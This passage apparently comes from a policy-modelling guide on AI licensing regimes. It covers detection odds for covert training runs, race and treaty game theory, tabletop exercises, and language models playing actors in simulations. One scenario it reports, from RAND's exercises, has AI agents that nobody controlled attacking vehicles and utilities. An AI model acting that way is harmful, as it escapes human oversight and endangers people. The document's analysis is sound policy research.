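Most detection evidence is easier to express as a chance per month, h, than as a total. A project escapes notice in one month with probability 1 − h. If the months are independent, it escapes for n months in a row with probability (1 − h)^n. The detection probability over the whole period is therefore

q = 1 − (1 − h)^n.

Suppose inspectors in the example have a 3% chance of finding an unlicensed run in any month, and the project lasts six months, including preparation. The chance of finding it during the project is then q = 1 − 0.97^6, or 0.167, barely above the break-even of 0.16 for a developer with $500 million to gain. If the optional chip registry raises the monthly chance to 12%, q rises to 0.536, which also exceeds the 0.475 needed to deter a developer with $2 billion to gain.

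A modeler can build h from separate methods in the same way. If three independent methods each have a 1% monthly chance of finding the hidden computing, their combined chance is just under 3%. To bring the total to 12%, the registry would need its own monthly chance of 9.3%, which is a lot to assume, particularly for chips whose owners never registered them.

The longer a hidden project runs, the more likely inspectors are to find it. A 1% chance of detection each month adds up to 70% over ten years, so even weak monitoring would probably expose a project as slow as the one in *AI 2040*. At the same monthly rate, inspectors would find only 6% of six-month projects.

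### When months and methods are not independent

The formula treats each month as an independent chance to find a project. In practice, a project may go unnoticed for three months because inspectors have no way of seeing it, in which case three more months will not help them.

To represent this, suppose 40% of unlicensed projects are in a blind spot where the monthly chance of being found is zero. The other 60% must then face a monthly chance of 5% for the first-month average to stay at 3%, or 20% for an average of 12%. The table shows how the totals change.

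| Length of project | 3% a month, independent | 3% average, with blind spot | 12% a month, independent | 12% average, with blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.087 | 0.086 | 0.319 | 0.293 |
| 6 months | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.536 | 0.443 |
| 12 months | 0.306 | 0.276 | 0.784 | 0.559 |
| 36 months | 0.666 | 0.505 | 0.990 | 0.600 |

Over six months, the blind spot lowers the detection probability q with the registry from 0.536 to 0.443, so the registry no longer deters the developer with $2 billion to gain. Without the registry, q drops slightly, to just below 0.16, and the change is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs. In both cases, q can never rise above 0.6, because inspectors never find 40% of projects. More generally, whenever some projects are harder to find than others, putting the average monthly chance into the formula overestimates the total chance of detection.

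Clues from different months can also add up, which helps inspectors. An odd electricity bill may mean nothing until a former employee complains. If the monthly chance rises steadily from 3% in the first month to 13% in the sixth, q is about 0.40, compared with 0.167 if it stays at 3%. This requires someone to keep and compare the clues, which in practice means an agency with access to several kinds of records.

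Different detection methods can miss the same projects. Suppose three methods would each find half of all projects. If they failed independently, together they would find 87.5%. If 20% of projects were invisible to all three and the methods were independent for the rest, they would find 76%. If they all missed the same projects, they would find only 50%.

Satellite images, aerial photographs and electricity records probably belong near the bottom of that range, because all three are less likely to reveal smaller sites. Adding electricity records to satellite images therefore raises the chance of detection by less than it would if the two methods were independent. Whistleblowers are a better complement because they notice different things, though a small site has fewer people who might report it.

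Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis covers detecting a project but not stopping it. If officials need a month to confirm a report and shut down the run, they must detect a six-month project within its first five months to stop it in time. The chance of doing so is 0.141 without the registry and 0.472 with it.

All these calculations leave some chance that a project goes unnoticed. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws on nuclear arms control to argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. A modeler who assumed that evaders always found the blind spot would reject every regime, including those that would deter most developers. The modeler can learn more by varying the size of the blind spot and recording when the conclusion changes.

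How much uncertainty is acceptable is a political decision. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* illustrates this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They failed to agree on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Inspections also gave each side a chance to spy, and the article predicts the same conflict over AI, where closer monitoring could expose valuable secrets. A model of an international agreement should therefore pair a higher h with a higher chance that a government refuses to sign.

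## Modelling rivalry between states

A government that expects a rival to race ahead may refuse to sign an agreement or may repeal an existing licensing law. To simulate this, a modeler needs a setting for tension, meaning how much rival states gain from being ahead and lose from being behind.

### Tension as a number

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents tension between countries with one coefficient. A country's security equals its own AI capability minus the coefficient times its rival's capability. With a coefficient of 0.5, two countries at capability 10 each score 5. If one pauses while the other goes on to 14, the scores become 3 and 9. Pausing always lowers a country's security in this formula, so both countries race and cut safety work to the minimum. This result is almost inevitable because the formula has no penalty for a disaster that hurts both countries.

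It is more useful to model rivalry with three separate numbers, because policies affect them differently: the value of leading, the loss from trailing, and distrust, which is the probability a government assigns to its rival cheating or being about to cheat. An offer to share the benefits of advanced AI would reduce the loss from trailing, whereas inspections mainly lower distrust. A licensing regime could raise distrust. According to an opinion article in China-US Focus, Washington increasingly treats Chinese AI development as a strategic challenge, while many in China see American-led AI rules as an attempt to contain their country.

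### The original race model

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which a journal published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The variable e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

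Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting s slightly raises a team's chance of winning at a rate of 1/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n among n teams. The gain and loss balance at

s = μ / (en),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

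The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams with μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row. Information about the teams' capabilities increases the danger, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. This matters for a licensing agreement because inspectors who count chips also reveal who is ahead.

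Enmity, e, combines the winner's advantage, W, and the cost of a disaster, C, which a modeler may want to vary separately. If W and C are both measured against the value of a safe win, rescaling the payoffs gives e = W/(1 + C). Enmity can therefore fall because a government cares less about losing or because it fears disaster more.

### When restraint can hold

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once and cannot make agreements. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) examine when two countries would both hold back from accelerating the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that builds it first receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the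 other still builds AGI first with probability x, which is below one half. If either or both accelerate, each country's payoff falls by c.

A country that accelerates while its rival holds back therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. If this is positive, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If it is negative, they are in a coordination game, in which each holds back if it expects the other to. With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, for example, they are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 1.2 and a coordination game if it is above.

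Even in a prisoner's dilemma, countries that deal with each other repeatedly can hold back because they fear that the other would resume racing. Suppose each receives 3 a year if both hold back and 1 a year if both race. A country that cheats while the other holds back receives 5, until the other notices and races from then on. Let δ be the weight a government puts on next year compared with this one, and L the number of years before the other country notices. Cheating pays 5 for L years and 1 a year after that. Adding up the payoffs shows that restraint is at least as good when

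3 ≥ 5(1 − δ^L) + δ^L, or δ^L ≥ 0.5.

In practice, inspectors will probably have some chance q of finding a violation each year, rather than finding it on a fixed date. The condition then becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). The table applies both conditions, using the monthly detection chances and the 40% blind spot from the earlier estimates of hidden computing.

| How cheating comes to light | Lowest δ at which restraint holds |
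|---|---|
| After one year | 0.50 |
| After two years | 0.71 |
| After four years | 0.84 |
| 12% chance a month | 0.56 |
| 3% chance a month | 0.77 |
| 12% average, with a 40% blind spot | 0.84 |
| 3% average, with a 40% blind spot | 0.92 |

Less patient governments can keep an agreement if detection is faster, but they need to be more patient if the payoff from cheating is larger. If that payoff were 9 instead of 5, they would need a δ of at least 0.75 when detection takes one year and 0.93 when it takes four.

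Distrust and the harm from trailing affect whether a government holds back in the first place. Suppose its δ is 0.8 and it thinks its rival might cheat from the first day. If being cheated does it little harm, so that it receives 0 a year until it notices, it will hold back as long as it puts the chance of cheating below 86% with one-year detection, or 61% with two-year detection. If trailing is so harmful that it receives −10 a year, the limits fall to 35% and 12%. In that case, halving the detection time roughly triples the chance of cheating that the government will accept, so faster verification can replace trust in this model.

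The limits also suggest that a little distrust might be enough to prevent an agreement. In *Surveying the Experts*, a poll by the Washington think tank CSIS, 34% of China specialists thought neither the United States nor China was likely to meet its commitments under their 2025 trade deal. That figure is a share of experts, not a probability, and it concerns soybeans and tariffs. But a government that saw a 34% chance that China or the United States would cheat on an AI agreement would be just under the 35% limit and far over the 12% one.

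Verification can replace trust only if inspectors can find most violations. With these payoffs, if half of all cheating could never be detected, no government would be patient enough to hold back. Abraham and colleagues also point out that restraint breaks down if both sides know when the game will end. Each would cheat in the final round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. A treaty with a fixed expiry date is vulnerable to this problem.

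Countries may also be near the end of the game without knowing when it will come. In another version of their model, AGI may arrive in any round, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI until then. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round and cheating has a net gain of 1, restraint must earn 0.11 more per round than accelerating before AGI arrives for an agreement to hold. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be 1. A modeler should therefore make agreements harder to sustain in the fast capability timelines.

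### Adoption by one country, by allies, or by both rivals

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and at full speed the leader takes another 18 months to build AI better than human experts in every field. The follower advances by doing its own research and learning from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. In the model, the leader can therefore hold back alone for a while.

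In Gan's calibration, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%, and a joint 12-month pause lowers it to 27%. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer, and a 24-month one lowers the chance to 7%. The starting level of risk comes from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the comparisons between policies are more informative than the percentages.

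Some domestic rules are worse than no rule when a rival is racing. One of Gan's policies, which closely resembles Amodei's speed limit, makes developers do their research with a model from some months earlier. Without a rival, it lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With a rival racing, it raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 87%, and a ceiling on monthly risk raises it to 97%. Both rules slow the leader most toward the end, when models are most dangerous, so the follower catches up and has powerful models but less safety research. Reserving 25% of compute for safety and only 5% for capabilities research throughout lowers the global chance to 41%.

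These results assume that the danger ends everywhere when the first country finishes. If the follower's program stays dangerous until it finishes too, the chance is 99% with a full race and 97% with the speed limit, so the limit no longer backfires. But under this assumption a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance, because the follower still has to complete its own development.

Gan also assumes that the follower keeps racing regardless of what the leader does. Armstrong and colleagues' model can show what happens if the follower adjusts. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 that don't know their capabilities, and suppose a law makes one of them take every precaution. The other no longer has to outrun a reckless rival, so its best safety level rises from 0.5 to about 0.82. The team without the law wins two-thirds of the time, but the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The team with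 the law also does better, as its expected payoff rises from 0.25 in the race to 0.33. But it could get about 0.43 by loosening the law to a safety level of 0.7 while its rival stayed at 0.82, so the result depends on a commitment that the rival believes. Whether a rival slows down too when the leader does may matter more than any detail of the licensing rules.

A national regime can also lose developers to other countries. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI told a British consultation on copyright that companies make strategic decisions about where to train models. A developer that moves legally faces no detection or penalty in the deterrence formula, so it leaves if the gain from avoiding the rules exceeds the cost of moving. With the example's $500 million gain and a moving cost of $300 million, it leaves. Shortening the review so that the gain falls to $200 million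 would keep it, unless a foreign government offered a subsidy of more than $100 million. Developers that leave also take skilled staff and methods abroad, so a model should shorten the lead with each departure.

If allies adopt the regime together, a developer has fewer places to move to, and the group controls more of the chip supply chain, which it can use to slow a rival outside the regime. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9, which suggests that protecting algorithms could matter more than restricting chips. Gan leaves out the drawbacks of these measures, including retaliation. Brookings' *Three potential pathways for US-China relations under Trump* describes how American tariffs of up to 140% led China to retaliate rather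 than concede, and how the two countries then agreed to a one-year truce in October 2025. The truce also suspended China's most severe export controls on rare earths. A modeler could include such controls as a possible response to chip restrictions.

In the worked example, the result depends heavily on who adopts the rules. Suppose the threshold falls by two-thirds each year, g = 3, and the rival state's developers are six months behind in both compute and algorithms. If only one country adopts the regime, the rival can train the dangerous model without a license in about 16 months, so the regime misses its three-year goal even if every domestic developer obeys. If allies join and stop the rival's largest runs from growing, the rival has to wait for better algorithms, which takes about 3.3 years, just past the deadline. At g = 6 it takes only 2.2 years. If both rivals adopt the regime, it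 can then fail only through covert projects or the end of the agreement.

A joint regime might license chip buyers as well as training runs. According to Astral Codex Ten, in *AI 2040* the United States and China tell chip companies to sell only to licensed customers, and both countries send auditors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging such agreements by how much a country would improve its chance of winning by being the first to break one. It predicts that verification will make agreements more stable, because a country that cheated would find it harder to build a large lead.

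### How agreements decline

An agreement can weaken even while everyone obeys it. In Gan's model, a joint pause freezes capability but countries keep adding chips, so a country that starts cheating later can move faster. The trailing country would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two. Inspections therefore have to become more frequent, and eventually they cost more than the countries gain by cooperating. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, that happens after 18.9 months.

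Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost prevents any agreement. If the leader needs a month to respond after discovering a violation, the limit falls to 14.8 months. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends the limit to 25.5 months, because cooperation becomes more valuable. More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement holds at the original monitoring cost. This is a problem for *AI 2040*, in which the AI Futures Project wants dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier.

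The threat to resume racing may also not be credible. In the repeated game, the victim of cheating always races in response, but Gan's payoffs assume a milder danger than the 80% chance of catastrophe in the race scenario. At 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than join the race, and a follower that knows this has no reason to fear the threat. The danger that motivates countries to negotiate can therefore make their agreement harder to enforce. Safety research gradually makes racing less dangerous and the threat more believable, so an agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

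One answer is a threat other than racing, such as the mutually assured compute destruction in *AI 2040*. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the threat would apply to computing capacity built after the deal and could work through kill switches that the rival controls. Destroying that capacity would remove the source of Gan's shrinking response time. The switches would also let each government disable data centers that the other's economy depended on, so a modeler should include the chance that one uses them by mistake or as blackmail.

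The AI Futures Project covers the end of its proposed agreement in a supplement called "Deal Decline." Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the project estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. At a constant annual rate, that is about 6.3% a year, or 18% over the worked example's three years. The individual authors give only a 3 to 15% chance that the plan happens at all. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs. A simulation can include both adoption and survival. If joint adoption has a 10% chance and the agreement has an 82% chance of lasting three years intact, the chance of a working joint regime throughout is about 8%.

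Expecting an agreement to fail also makes it more likely to fail. A yearly collapse risk of 6.3% reduces an effective δ of 0.9 to 0.84, because a government cares less about future cooperation that may never come. That is still above the 0.77 needed for restraint when inspectors have a 3% chance each month of finding a violation. If the yearly risk rose to 15%, δ would fall to about 0.77, and restraint could barely be sustained. A model with a fixed collapse rate leaves out this feedback.

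### Losing the lead or losing the race for everyone

Opponents argue that national restrictions would give rivals the lead. After a 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China," pointing to Alibaba's plans to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument in 2024, calling the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful." If he is right, any licensing regime would be unilateral. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes his argument in order to dispute it.

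Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a government would race to build superintelligence because it believed this would give it a decisive military advantage. But if that belief is true, the race itself raises the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that states face a trust problem, in which each would hold back if it believed the other would too. The argument depends on governments believing in all these dangers, since one that expects a large advantage and little risk still has a reason to race.

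*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) provides a model that can be used to test these assumptions together. Each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. W and C have the same meanings as before, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome of the race is. The table applies the paper's formulas to two evenly matched states. Between the two values of C, racing and pausing are both stable, and the result depends on what each state expects the other to do.

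| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Only racing is stable if C is below | Only pausing is stable if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The argument that licensing gives away the lead is strongest in the first row, where the winner takes everything and a burst of speed almost decides the race. When the outcome is more uncertain, racing helps less, and a much smaller fear of disaster is enough to make states pause. A state that is well ahead may also pause while a trailing state races to try to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising, citing polls, expert statements and new safety institutes. That evidence is fairly weak, since one of their examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, was revoked after the change of administration.

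Whether regulation helps also depends on how soon the race will end. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses an evolutionary model in which developers copy strategies that earn more. If someone can achieve supremacy soon, developers that ignore safety win at society's expense, and regulation may help. Society can sometimes benefit from more risk-taking if supremacy is further off. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) adds that even in a short race, unconditional sanctions can suppress useful innovation.

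All these models assume that players respond to payoffs, but people may respond more to being behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted fewer unsafe choices at 90% than at 60% but found no significant difference.

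Their later, exploratory analysis found that a rival's unsafe choice in the previous round nearly doubled the odds of an unsafe choice, and that players who fell behind tended to take more risks. How volunteers play a short game is weak evidence about governments, but it is a reason to run the example with a second kind of rival that races whenever it falls behind or sees the other side cheat, even when its payoffs favor restraint. Under that rule, a false report of cheating could end an agreement that both governments wanted to keep.

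## Letting people or language models play the actors

In the formal models of evasion and rivalry, an actor can choose only from the moves the modeler has listed. A developer complies or evades, and a state races or holds back. Real actors do other things, as Anthropic did in June when it switched off two models for everyone. A modeler can look for moves like that by having people or language models play the roles and respond in their own words.

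### How to run a tabletop exercise

Governments and think tanks usually call a played exercise a tabletop exercise. RAND has run hundreds of them to prepare governments and companies for advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. It built the series to be easy to repeat, so a session lasts two hours and players need no preparation.

Organizers start with a scenario and a set of roles. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which 10 to 16 people played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator played the national security adviser and chaired the meeting. Players represented the interests of their assigned office but didn't have to imitate anyone who had held it.

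The organizers then decide what each player knows. In the RAND sessions, everyone heard the same incomplete briefing, in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knew who was responsible. An exercise on licensing needs separate briefings, because evasion depends on what the other side can't see. One player might get a card with the value of a developer's next model, and another a card with the agency's inspection budget.

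In each turn, the players read a briefing, discuss it and decide what to do, and then an umpire works out the consequences and briefs them again. RAND used two turns, set a week apart, and wrote the second in advance. In it, the attackers turned out to be AI agents that nobody controlled. A prewritten turn makes sessions easier to compare, but the players' first decisions can't change what happens next. To test a regime, the umpire has to let decisions affect later events, under rules settled before play begins.

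The session ends with a debrief. RAND's facilitators ask players to reassess their first-turn decisions and, in some sessions, to work backward to what could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record the discussion throughout. The debrief is often the most useful part for a modeler, because players can describe moves they considered and rejected.

The example regime's three-year goal divides into six turns of six months. The umpire would need the figures below, which come from the example timeline with a threefold yearly efficiency gain. Both compute columns are in units of 10^26 operations, so the licensing threshold is 1.

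| Turn | Months | Compute needed for the dangerous model, at the start | H100-equivalents needed for a 100-day run | Largest affordable run, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–6 | 10 | 290,000 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 7–12 | 5.8 | 167,000 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 13–18 | 3.3 | 97,000 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 19–24 | 1.9 | 56,000 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 25–30 | 1.1 | 32,000 | 21 |
| 6 | 31–36 | 0.64 | 19,000 | 45 |

For 15 months, from late in turn 2 until about a month into turn 5, a player who wants the dangerous model has to apply, break the law or think of something else.

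Suppose a player secretly tells the umpire that a six-month unlicensed project is under way. The umpire draws a number from 1 to 1,000, and inspectors find the project if the number is 167 or lower. With the optional chip registry, the cutoff rises to 536. Both cutoffs come from the six-month detection probabilities estimated earlier. The umpire should write down the player's decision and reasons before drawing, to keep the player's response to the regime separate from the luck of the draw.

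### What the AI exercises have found

Smith and colleagues' players disagreed about how to respond because they disagreed about who was responsible for the attack. If China had launched it, they thought the United States should prepare for conflict over Taiwan. If an AI agent had acted by itself, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. Doing both would be very hard. A licensing authority could face the same problem if it detects a large unregistered cluster without knowing whose it is. The deterrence formula omits this problem because it assumes that detecting a violation also identifies the violator.

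Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report six sessions of a game about a race to build AGI. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had crossed what it considered the AGI threshold and asked for government support. Players who expected whoever built AGI first to gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, which would have required cutting short the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with China.

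That split matches the winner's advantage and the harm from a disaster in the formal race models, which is mild evidence that officials think in those terms. It also suggests that a government with a licensing law might suspend it for its own leading developer as soon as a rival seemed close, a move those models lack. If there were a 5% chance of that each year, the law would have about an 86% chance of staying in force for the example's three years.

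In 2026, RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed its developer. Acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. The officials also could not independently evaluate the model, so they depended on the developer's account of its risks.

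In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards as open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The officials lost their influence over FlowGPT's developer. The example regime has the same weakness, since it controls who may train a model but has no rule about publishing one. A modeler could add an event in which someone releases a dangerous model openly, after which refusing licenses to others achieves much less.

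The reluctance to punish a national champion is easier to quantify. If a favored developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will waive the example's $2 billion penalty, its expected penalty when caught is $1 billion. The break-even detection probability for a $500 million gain then rises from 0.16 to 0.27. Inspectors who find 16.7% of six-month projects would therefore deter an ordinary developer but not the champion.

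Players also point to tools they wish they had. Officials in the European sessions, who had spent much of their time debating what kind of event they were facing, suggested pre-agreed triggers for declaring a crisis. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND exercise, the suggestions included monitoring the proliferation of advanced AI and better early warning of biological threats. Such lists are useful to people drafting a regime, though players who have just been through a simulated disaster tend to ask for more safeguards of every kind.

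The longest-running AI exercise is Intelligence Rising, in which players act as the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. A pattern these facilitators saw repeatedly is worth including in a model. But facilitators remember striking games better than dull ones, so their impressions are a poor guide to how often something happened.

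Exercises also make events look more dramatic than they'd probably be. According to a 2026 War on the Rocks article on wargame design, games push players toward action in a way that reality doesn't. A company facing a ten-month license review would mostly fill in forms and wait, which nobody does in a two-hour game. A modeler should use an exercise to find moves they hadn't considered, but not assume that developers will act as often as the players did.

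### Why a few games give no probabilities

Running a few games is a much better way to discover that a move exists than to estimate how common it is. Suppose players make a certain move in 20% of games. The table gives the chance of seeing that move at least once. It also gives the highest true rate that would still be plausible, at the usual 95% standard, for a move that never appeared.

| Number of games | Chance of seeing a 20% move at least once | Highest plausible rate for a move that never appeared |
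|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 6 | 74% | 39% |
| 43 | Over 99% | 7% |

Four games would probably reveal the move, but if it didn't appear, players might still make it in half of all games. If it appeared in two of the four, the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 games, or 1,200 people at 12 per game. Adding players to each game doesn't help, because a group that reaches one decision together counts as one observation.

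These calculations also treat every game as a repeat of the same experiment, but RAND's sessions differed. Analysts filled 12 of the 14 seats in the first Robot Insurgency session, while current and former government officials filled all 11 in the fourth, and the organizers adjusted the scenario slightly as they went. Smith and colleagues are therefore waiting until they have many more runs of each scenario before judging which policies work best.

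Even 1,000 perfectly matched games would measure only how such players behave in such a game. If 30% of the people playing developers chose to evade licensing, a modeler couldn't use 30% as the chance that a real company would do so, because the players risked neither money nor prison.

### Language models as players

Language models can play the same roles far more quickly. A program describes the role and the situation to a model, asks for a decision, works out the result and repeats. *War on the Rocks* estimates that models can play hundreds of games in hours, compared with dozens over months for human players.

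In the simplest arrangement, a model plays one side against people. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports a test that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen NATO defense attachés and other military representatives played against ChatGPT, which took the role of Russia. The game's five turns covered about a day of a crisis near Svalbard. The prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions, set a penalty for escalation, and told the model to make one national decision each turn.

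The model invented a baseless but plausible legal justification for Russia's presence, and the NATO players had to debate how to answer it. When Norway tried to board a drilling platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN Security Council, halted Arctic oil exports and staged video of the boarding. Some allies wanted to press on and others to hold back. A model playing a developer's lawyers might test a licensing statute's definitions in the same way, which would be worth trying before legislators vote on them.

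Experts on Russia thought the player was too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or took a wildly disproportionate step, and it once proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no evident purpose. Wolfe attributes this partly to the escalation penalty, which rewarded caution, and partly to language models' tendency to give measured, consensus-style answers. A simulated government would probably share this flaw, and few careful prompts would have led it to issue the June order against Anthropic.

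People and models can also play on the same side. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by the CIA and In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for intelligence agencies. In the project, people play open-ended war games alongside or against simulated characters.

Larger simulations use no human players. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI developers, a benchmark maker, a regulator, the media and four types of funder over 40 monthly rounds. Language models make strategic choices, such as how a developer divides its budget between research, safety and product work. Fixed rules determine everything else, including the behavior of 51 customer groups. The program shows every actor the published scores and that actor's own plans, but hides the developers' true abilities from all of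 them.

Dave and colleagues can replace the language models in their simulation with simple rules. They use many rule-based runs to look for statistical patterns, and fewer runs with language models to read the reasoning behind particular moves. When they hid benchmark questions from developers, scores moved closer to customers' actual satisfaction on most benchmarks but further away on a few. They present such results as hypotheses for others to test. A licensing simulation could use the same setup, with true and reported training compute in place of ability and benchmark score.

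It's harder to tell whether simulated actors resemble real ones. In the insurance simulation by Yuan and colleagues, a small language model played 300 firms. The program showed each firm three of the four AI vendors at a time. One validity check found that firms considered three vendors, as theories of limited attention suggest, but this confirms only that the software worked. The fall in bankruptcies with insurance was also small. Across three pairs of runs, 13 of 900 firms went bankrupt without insurance and four of 900 with it.

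Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used language models as simulated people or organizations, and found that 15 checked their simulations only by judging whether they seemed plausible.

### GPS-Bench

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which reports that review, was built to check simulations against what happened rather than judge them by plausibility. Le, Bui and colleagues collected the full text of 1,233 laws, regulations and other AI policy documents and linked them to lobbying disclosures, company filings and trade data. People labeled 679 cases by hand, and a separate language model labeled 4,235 more from retrieved evidence. Documents dated before 2024 serve as training examples and later ones as the test. The main results use only cases that people labeled or that official records settle.

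For each policy, a model must predict whether the policy passes, which of 34 kinds of actor it affects, and whether it helps or harms each one. Macro-F1 scores the help-or-harm predictions from 0 to 1 and gives both answers equal weight, so always guessing the more common answer scores only 0.39. GPT-3.5 produced the scores below without training on the examples.

| Arrangement | Score on whether a policy helps or harms each actor |
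|---|---|
| One model reasons about all actors together | 0.77 |
| A separate agent answers for each actor | 0.65 |
| Separate agents see one another's answers and revise once | 0.64 |
| Separate agents exchange messages for three rounds | 0.70 |

A single model covering all the actors did better than separate agents because a policy's effects are relative. A rule that restricts large platforms may help regulators and consumers, which is easier to see when considering all the actors together. A typical policy affected about five of the 34 kinds of actor, but separate agents reported effects on their own actors far more often than that.

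The gain from conversation looks fragile. In a smaller test with another model, separate agents initially scored 0.735, and none of three ways of communicating raised the score in up to 20 rounds. When agents tried to persuade chosen partners, the score fell to 0.65. Agents sent 77% of their messages to actors who already agreed with them.

Fine-tuning (training a model further on examples) helped more. A small open model playing individual actors improved from 0.604 to 0.673 with the human-labeled examples, and to 0.716 with the machine-labeled ones added. Le and colleagues scored this model on different cases, so 0.716 can't be compared directly with 0.77.

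Detailed role descriptions, each a paragraph about what an actor wants and fears, raised the scores of two models but lowered a third model's from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding examples of how similar actors had fared under earlier policies brought all three to 0.70 or above.

Jurisdiction was the main predictor of whether a proposal passed. Predictions based only on jurisdiction scored 0.86 in balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. A language model that read about the policy itself scored 0.80, or 0.89 when it was also given the events that led up to the proposal. On a set of 329 American bills, where jurisdiction is less informative, two models that saw only the titles scored 0.55 and 0.51, so a modeler shouldn't rely on a language model to predict whether Congress will adopt a licensing law.

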